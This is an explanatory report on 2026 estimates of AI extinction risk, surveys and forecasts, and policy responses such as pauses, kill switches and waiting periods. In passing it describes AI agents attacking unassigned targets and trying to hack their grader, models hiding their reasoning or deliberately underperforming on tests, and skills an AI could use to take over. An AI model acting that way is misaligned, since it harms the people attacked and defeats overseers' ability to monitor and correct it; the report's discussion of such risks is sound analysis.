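On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company with a public warning. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects this post and others from the same few days. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously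 high".

Higher figures followed in October. Geoffrey Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In his *Time* essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, but added that it "depends on what we do next" (EconoTimes, *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026).

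Irving's 50 percent reflects several basic disagreements about AI that remain open, and he does not claim it is precise. It is a weaker statement than a coin's 50 percent chance of heads, because good evidence could move it to 5 or 95 percent, whereas no amount of study will change the coin's odds. Ignorance alone would not justify 50 percent, since someone who counts three possible outcomes (extinction, survival without control, and a good future) could just as well give each a third. Irving gives reasons based on what AI systems can do, what might motivate them and how people may respond, but readers have to judge those reasons for themselves.

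Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has recently avoided giving numerical probabilities. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). A takeover might leave people alive, so it is a different event from the one Hubinger and Irving describe.

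Christiano's older figures show how much the choice of event matters. In 2023 he gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time, by whatever means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46 percent, far above LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent, but a list about deaths alone would put him at 20 percent.

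### Asking researchers in general

People who volunteer a p(doom) in public are not typical of AI researchers. To find out what the rest think, the research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at major AI conferences. Its 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, most of them academics, according to Alexander. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and serious loss of human power.

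Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the very similar 2023 survey as her example. Her team emailed every author it could find from six leading venues. Of 18,459 working addresses, 2,778 people answered at least one question, which AI Impacts reports as a response rate of 15 percent. Each person received one of three versions of the extinction question at random:

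- One asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause the outcome, with no time limit. The median answer was 5 percent.
- One asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years. The median was again 5 percent.
- One asked only about a catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10 percent.

These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2024 result is near the top of that range or above it, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more worried.

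Other changes in wording have made much larger differences. In the same 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2116. Karger and colleagues (2023) reminded some people that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000, then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". This group's answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Grace replies that only one study has found such a large effect. She also doubts that someone who thinks the risk is tiny would write 5 percent when they could have written 0 or 1.

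Critics also worry that frightened researchers were more likely to respond. But the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Researchers who said they had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so the result does not depend on people who were already worried. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano said that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer, correcting for this would lower the share giving at least 10 percent from about 40 to about 20 percent. He thought such a strong effect was implausible, and even then one researcher in five would have a p(doom) of at least 10 percent, a risk few people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

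Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, who regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. It also quotes Grace's response that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. Van Erven's complaint is a good reason not to treat the median as a measurement of the risk, but it does not undermine Grace's narrower claim that concern is common in the field.

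*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could take that position at almost any p(doom), for instance out of concern about jobs.

Two other recent studies put versions of the AI Impacts question to different kinds of respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5 percent among people at a Harvard event on the subject, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question was worded differently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, so their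 answer probably reflects the human debate and gives no independent support to any position in it.

Experts may also disagree because they know different arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

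### Forecasters and their record

AI researchers have no special training in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting short-term political and economic events. Among the 169 participants, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3.9 percent. The two groups' estimates hardly moved closer after they exchanged arguments, according to a passage from the tournament's report that a reader posted on the website of the podcast The Studies Show. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus fall between the groups. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

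Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI experts gave 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Across all the resolved questions, on AI and other subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found the two groups about equally accurate.

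This record weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' very low figure over the experts' higher one. It does not prove that the experts are right about extinction. A person can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be right that people will control it, and nobody has a track record on questions that take 75 years to resolve.

### Should anyone publish a number?

Hubinger's post drew several rebukes within a week. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, argues that a probability implies expertise and evidence that do not exist. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10 percent, most people assume they are hearing an expert estimate. Gold points out that during COVID-19, epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology to draw on. Hubinger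 finished college in 2019, and no one has experience of AI-caused extinction. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain them without "a made-up probability".

But an expert who leaves out the number is still guessing. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When their colleague Sherman Kent later asked what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Christiano's "high risk" is equally hard to interpret. Grace adds that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than an unstated one. Gold's objection also applies to low estimates, because LeCun has no more data on superintelligence than Hubinger. The objection does justify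 asking researchers to give a range and say that it is a personal judgement.

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, is more concerned with the effects of fear. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), he confesses to a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends told a room full of students that a virus was spreading through their computers. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they owned up. Cantrill concludes that experts hold the public's trust and must not raise an alarm without evidence to match. He also doubts the claim itself, arguing that AI can act in the physical world only as far as people allow and that robots are not about to replace them.

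Cantrill knew that his virus did not exist, whereas Hubinger apparently believes what he wrote. An expert who believes in a grave danger and keeps quiet would also betray the public's trust, and in L'Aquila a reassurance did the harm. A hostile AI would not necessarily need robots if it could persuade or pay people to act for it. Cantrill's stronger point is that fear spreads among experts too, until the number of frightened people looks like evidence. Fifty researchers who have read the same books provide less independent evidence than fifty pathologists who have each examined a different slice of the tumour.

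The journalist Amanda Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) points out that rain forecasts rely on physics and long records, and that the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights. She thinks combining many experts' hunches about AI only turns many baseless numbers into one.

Participants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities for events with no close precedent, such as a particular country leaving a currency union. The best are well calibrated over hundreds of these questions, so a probability can be informative even without a record of similar cases. But most of the questions resolve within about a year, which makes them poor evidence of anyone's accuracy over a decade. Averaging experts' estimates also cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If every expert makes the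 same mistaken assumption, the average will reflect it too.

Shendruk also describes Hubinger's estimate as a chance of destruction "by 2030", when he wrote "within the next decade". This small mistake changes what the estimate means, because a 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, but over four years it is about 2.6 percent a year.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), accepts that the researchers are sincere. He regards Coxon's account as good evidence of what people at the companies think, but poor evidence of whether they are right. In his view, people at the companies know little about how war works and underestimate humanity. Even if a superintelligent system wanted to destroy humanity, someone would still have to explain how it could kill everyone, and Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation.

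People who worry about AI often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict the moves. This is a fair point about chess, where both players have the same pieces, but it is less convincing about a conflict in which one side begins with all the armies and power stations. Irving tries to be more specific. According to the summary of his essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), he names four skills that would be enough: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and coordination among many AI agents. This list still does not explain how eight billion people would die. Marcus's objection is strongest against literal extinction and weaker against Christiano's takeover, which does not require killing everyone. It also matters for the surveys, since Grace acknowledges that her respondents may have put little of their probability on extinction itself.

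### Gowers and the layers of argument

A person can examine the reasons for an estimate without having a reference class. The mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers set out to do this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes as a near-beginner for other beginners and does not try to persuade them of a particular view of the risk, because he is too uncertain himself.

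Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people think of when they first consider the question, the next contains the standard replies, the one after that contains the answers to those replies, and so on. His main objection used to be that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He raised this with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never published, and he now thinks he was offering little more than bottom-layer arguments.

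The usual reply to "AI doesn't want anything" is that a chess program has no human desires but still chooses moves that lead to checkmate, and that the danger requires nothing more. A sceptic can answer that programmers gave the chess program a single goal, while a language model learned to continue all kinds of text. The counterargument is that companies now train models to complete long tasks despite obstacles, which rewards them for behaving as if they had goals. A reader who follows this exchange still doesn't have a probability, but can see that "AI doesn't want anything" is not enough to justify a p(doom) of zero.

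Gowers admits that he had avoided the subject. He wondered whether he could look his baby grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. His admission illustrates that low estimates can serve a motive, just as people often suspect high ones do.

He joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which his fellow Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman founded in September, because he did not know how worried to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The 0.1 is as much of a guess as any p(doom), and nobody could tell afterwards whether the true reduction was 0.1 points or zero. That hardly matters for some mathematicians changing their research topic, because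 they would lose little even if it were zero, but the same calculation would be a poor basis for closing an industry.

### Tests of AI: a scan or a risk factor?

Tests of current systems could provide better evidence. A medical scan can show a tumour, while a risk factor such as a BRCA1 mutation only makes one more likely. Two findings from 2026 suggest that testing an AI system is closer to finding a risk factor than to seeing a tumour.

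In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The result shows that the models have the first of Irving's four skills to a high degree, but not that they would use it against people, because the institute had told them to break in.

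Irving also writes, according to *Media Monitor*, that the latest and most capable models increasingly hide their thoughts from people. This is more worrying than skill at hacking because it makes every other test less reliable. A tumour can also look harmless on a biopsy, but not because it changes its appearance when a doctor examines it.

These results are incomplete even as risk factors. Researchers followed carriers of BRCA1 mutations to learn how many develop cancer, but nobody has comparable data on how often AI that learns to hack leads to catastrophe. Suppose such a result is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent should then raise it to about 2 percent, and someone who put it at 50 percent should raise it to about 67 percent. Both have reason to worry more, but they still disagree about as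 much as before.

Tests have been more useful for ruling out danger than for diagnosing it. A model that can't hack, persuade, plan or deceive is very unlikely to take over the world, whatever its aims, so poor results are reassuring, provided the model isn't deliberately underperforming. As models pass more of the tests, developers lose that reassurance but still don't have a diagnosis.

### What a rough estimate can justify

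How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its intended use. In the earlier worked example, where a catastrophe costs 100 units, a rule that companies must report dangerous test results was worthwhile above a risk of 0.5 percent, and a pause that removed 30 percent of the risk was worthwhile above 3.3 percent. A testing programme that costs 0.001 units and leads to decisions that remove 1 percent of the risk would be worthwhile above 0.1 percent.

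| Estimate | Testing (0.1%) | Reporting rule (0.5%) | Pause (3.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: below 0.01% | No | No | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% | Yes | No | No |
| Metaculus, 2026: about 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022: 3.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI researchers' median, 2023: 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irving, 2026: about 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table can't settle what anyone should do, because its costs are invented and its estimates refer to different events and dates. It does show that the case for a pause is much more sensitive to the exact probability than the case for testing. The estimates from Metaculus users and the tournament's AI experts differ by less than one percentage point, far less than the error in either figure, yet they fall on opposite sides of the line for a pause. Someone who starts from the researchers' 5 percent would still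 have reason to test even if that figure were 50 times too high.

An uncalibrated estimate is therefore enough to justify further testing and modest precautions, because both remain worthwhile even if the estimate is several times too high. It can't by itself justify a drastic action such as a long worldwide halt, which also depends on whether the halt would work and how fast the danger would arrive. Opponents of a halt can't rely on the uncertainty either, because not knowing the probability is no reason to act as if it were zero.

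Irving goes further. He thinks the main disagreements will not be resolved until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now. If he is right about the timing, waiting for a proper diagnosis means going untreated. Doctors accept this reasoning for acute promyelocytic leukaemia, but only because a few days of the drug do little harm and a genetic test soon shows whether to stop. A pause would be comparable only if it were short, governments could end it, and researchers had some result to wait for.

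## Which steps are expected for AI, and which have been taken

People worried about AI risk have proposed responses besides a pause, from open letters to a legal ban. By early December 2026, individuals and companies had taken several of the easier steps, almost all voluntarily. Governments had few binding rules in force, and no country had agreed to stop developing advanced AI.

### Seven steps in order of cost

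An escalation step is a more costly or forceful response that people take when a risk passes some threshold. This list puts seven of them in rough order of what they would cost AI companies and the people who hope to benefit from AI:

1. A public warning. The Center for AI Safety organised the best-known one, the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
2. Resignation. Yoshua Bengio called for this in an October 2026 post titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".
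3. Outside testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make it compulsory for the most advanced models.
4. Emergency plans and drills. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, describes a system for detecting a dangerous AI project and shutting it down.
5. A pause tied to a trigger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can monitor AI better.
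6. An international halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider this the most credible way to avoid human extinction.
7. A ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in the US Congress that would outlaw superintelligence.

The order is approximate. A resignation can end one person's career while costing the company very little, and a pause of a few days might be cheaper than a year of outside testing. The last two steps, a halt and a ban, overlap. A halt would be an agreement among countries that lasts until scientists can show it is safe to continue, while one country could pass a ban alone and never lift it.

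### Detection, alarm and shutdown

Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote *Taking control* with the AI Safety Summit in mind, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The emergency plan in the paper works in three stages:

- Detection: government regulators constantly monitor the most advanced AI projects for catastrophic risks.
- Alarm: if the risk rises above an acceptable level, or a catastrophe looks imminent, the regulators activate the plan and alert everyone who has to act.
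- Response: they stop the dangerous system's training, or cut off access to it if people are already using it. Miotti calls this a "kill switch".

Regulators would also hold regular drills in which they pretended that the risk had become unacceptable and timed how long it took to stop a training run or withdraw a model. A drill could expose a problem, such as a data centre where nobody answers the phone at night, before it caused harm.

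Miotti wants an international body to run this system and to be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI. Everyone else would face a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations for training a model, which the paper describes as about the size of ChatGPT. Developers have used far more than that to train today's leading models, so a government that adopted the cap now would outlaw the kind of training that produced them.

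A single country could still set up the alarm and the drills without the rest of the plan. But its regulators could shut down only the data centres they knew about and had power over, and they could not recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, once copies had spread. Miotti also gives no figure for an acceptable risk. Officials would have to agree on one beforehand or argue about it during the crisis. Astronomers settled on their 1 percent threshold about seven years before an asteroid first crossed it.

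Part of Miotti's case for government control is that companies' own safety policies were too weak. Under the policies of the time, a company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities but did not have to specify what it would do if it found one. It could also abandon its limits if it thought a competitor was behaving more dangerously. Miotti would shift the burden of proof to companies, requiring them to show that a system was safe before building it, as nuclear plant operators must.

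### Building an off switch first

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions they would need to halt dangerous AI work on demand. Governments might later decide on a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers had good reason to be confident that they could resume without causing a catastrophe.

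The switch would depend heavily on specialised chips. Developers need many thousands of them to train a leading model, so inspectors who knew where the chips were could check how companies used them. Governments would also have to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere. Many details are unsettled, and Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including what an emergency plan should contain and which computers inspectors would have to monitor during a halt.

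They rate the risk of losing control of AI under their plan, an off switch and halt, and under three alternatives. The risk is low under their plan, medium under a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and high under both a race led by the US government and light regulation like today's. These ratings are the judgements of two people who already favoured a halt, though they also say it would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and carries a medium risk of leaving the world stuck with a harmful regime.

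The argument for the switch is stronger than the argument for the halt, because it should also appeal to people who think a halt is unnecessary. They might change their minds after a frightening test result, and without a switch, governments would then need months or years to locate chips and negotiate inspections. Under the formula for when a pause is worthwhile, a switch would have much smaller downsides than a pause and would increase the share of the risk that a later pause could remove.

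### A definition of urgency

Governments with limited staff also need a way to decide which AI risks to deal with first. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) proposes one. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the report's contributors include Chinese AI companies and researchers from several European universities.

In this scheme, the urgency of a risk depends on how much harm it is already doing, how fast that harm can spread, and how much time is left to intervene. The risk's potential consequences depend on how many people it could affect, how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. The two scales together produce four kinds of response:

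| | Limited, easily corrected consequences | Widespread, lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Act quickly to contain the harm | Test before release and prepare to intervene |
| Less urgent | Routine checks | Long-term monitoring |

AI that could lead to superintelligence belongs in the top right, and the report advises caution in both researching and deploying it until developers have established that it is safe and controllable. The report sets no numerical thresholds, so two governments could follow its advice and reach different conclusions about the same model.

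The definition applies more clearly to AI fraud than to extinction. Criminals already use cloned voices to steal money, so fraud is urgent because of the harm it does now. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so it can be urgent only because it might spread quickly or leave little time to react. Those reasons are enough in medicine, where doctors treat pressure on the spinal cord as an emergency while the patient can still walk.

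The paper also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had created institutions to deal with AI but were weaker at testing models and checking that companies followed the rules. At most seven countries (fewer than 30 percent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises also lagged. Countries may have secret plans that the assessment missed, but these would be of limited use in an emergency that required companies and foreign governments to cooperate.

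### Resignations and protests

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to AI risk, and some of Coxon's former colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, also gave warnings. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. According to Digital Market Reports, Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio published his call for others to leave.

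The companies changed course at about the same time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay calling for slower progress. The resignations probably added to the pressure, but both companies were also dealing with AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers, so it is hard to tell how much difference one departure made.

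Bengio's advice also has a drawback, because the companies would lose the employees most likely to object to something dangerous. Amodei thinks safety-minded people can influence the industry by choosing where they work. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but if it is right, employees who leave and publicly explain why could have a similar effect.

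The Stop AI protesters want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which only a legislature can enact. They have risked arrest, but their protests count as a public warning under the seven steps.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI has come closest to a pause tied to a trigger. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

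*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes the incident as an attack by a swarm of AI agents on targets that nobody had told them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program grading their performance. OpenAI responded with tighter security for its research systems, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and more work on alignment. It had launched Astra by 11 September, 24 days after announcing the pause.

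This sequence resembles active surveillance in prostate cancer. OpenAI had defined a warning sign in advance, and it slowed down and added safeguards when the sign appeared. But OpenAI chose the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it, and decided when to resume. It was also competing with other AI developers, whereas the doctors and patients in the ProtecT trial faced no such competition.

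OpenAI has since proposed stricter conditions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, each document would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. In November Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft, so it is unclear whether its own training would pass Altman's test.

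Pachocki's proposal uses a simpler measurement, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. It tends to fall as models become more capable. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other limits would. Pachocki points out that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score badly on ordinary text.

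OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, goes further in principle. It calls for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. So far these are only proposals, and OpenAI's rivals have not agreed to them.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He mentions surviving an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, but he uses this to show what technology can achieve and does not compare AI to a tumour.

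Ball gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to help substantially in building their successors, including at Anthropic, and the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable swarm with the same faults might do. He still thought the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was premature. He wrote that models at that time could not act coherently for long or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. On this view, a pause achieves little until there is a system dangerous enough to study, which is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry first and wait later.

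The September essay set out a three-part plan. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments would help control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part, and Nolan (2026) reported the decision the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators have since started work.

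On 30 November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

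Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days at this point. The delays are meant to prevent AI systems from designing their successors faster than people can check them.

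He did not endorse a general pause, which he called "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public promise. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the evaluators inside the company might.

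A third commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60 percent when only its rivals do, stopping would make things worse, even though a 20 percent risk of disaster is terrible. This argument holds only if Anthropic's presence doesn't make its rivals go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that it does make them go faster, because a company that tries to lead the industry on safety by staying ahead also draws others into a race to superintelligence. He regards even Anthropic's safety standards as "woefully inadequate".

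### How much time the measures buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) was published the day after Amodei's second essay. It gives an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 17 that Anthropic waits.

The estimate comes from a simulation of AI progress in which AI speeds up AI research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) favour a version that starts from how much faster engineers work with AI. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast as they would without it, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double and extend the trend until AI could replace a company's human programmers. Two doublings would raise a gain of 0.5 to 2, and engineers would then work three times as fast as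 without AI.

The delay has little effect in the simulation because it holds back only one training run. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, with help from their existing models, and can use whatever they discover when the run starts. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

A waiting period causes a longer delay if a company applies it to every new AI model. The next table gives the median delays that Lifland reports for the arrival of two kinds of AI. It also includes figures for superintelligence that Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated with the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

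| Waiting period | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | AI that can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Later milestones slip by more than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait again. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his first essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait for each generation would gain about a third of a year.

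All these figures depend on an uncertain model. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance that AI would match the best human researchers before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all of the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. A forecast that can change so much in three months can't be accurate to the day. But even if the true effect of the training delay were five times the estimate, it would be only about two weeks.

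Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can use up much of a company's lead without moving the date of dangerous AI very far. Days of delay also don't measure the whole benefit, since the time was meant for better security and alignment, and stolen model weights could do harm long before anyone builds superintelligence.

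### Voluntary promises and binding law

In the United States, the main government action so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline will not have broken a law. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

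The White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his essay. Either government could use it to warn the other, which is a small part of the emergency plan Miotti described. The hotline doesn't give either government a way to detect or shut down a dangerous project.

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* magazine objects that it would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. If its sponsors reintroduce it, it will have a better chance because Democrats will control both houses, though President Trump could still veto it. In November Casar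 named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for a pause and a ban, according to *Newsweek*. The speech has no legal effect, because under US law the president declares national emergencies. Like the House of Commons' climate declaration, it may still help build support for binding measures.

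The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale in the EU, and fining companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

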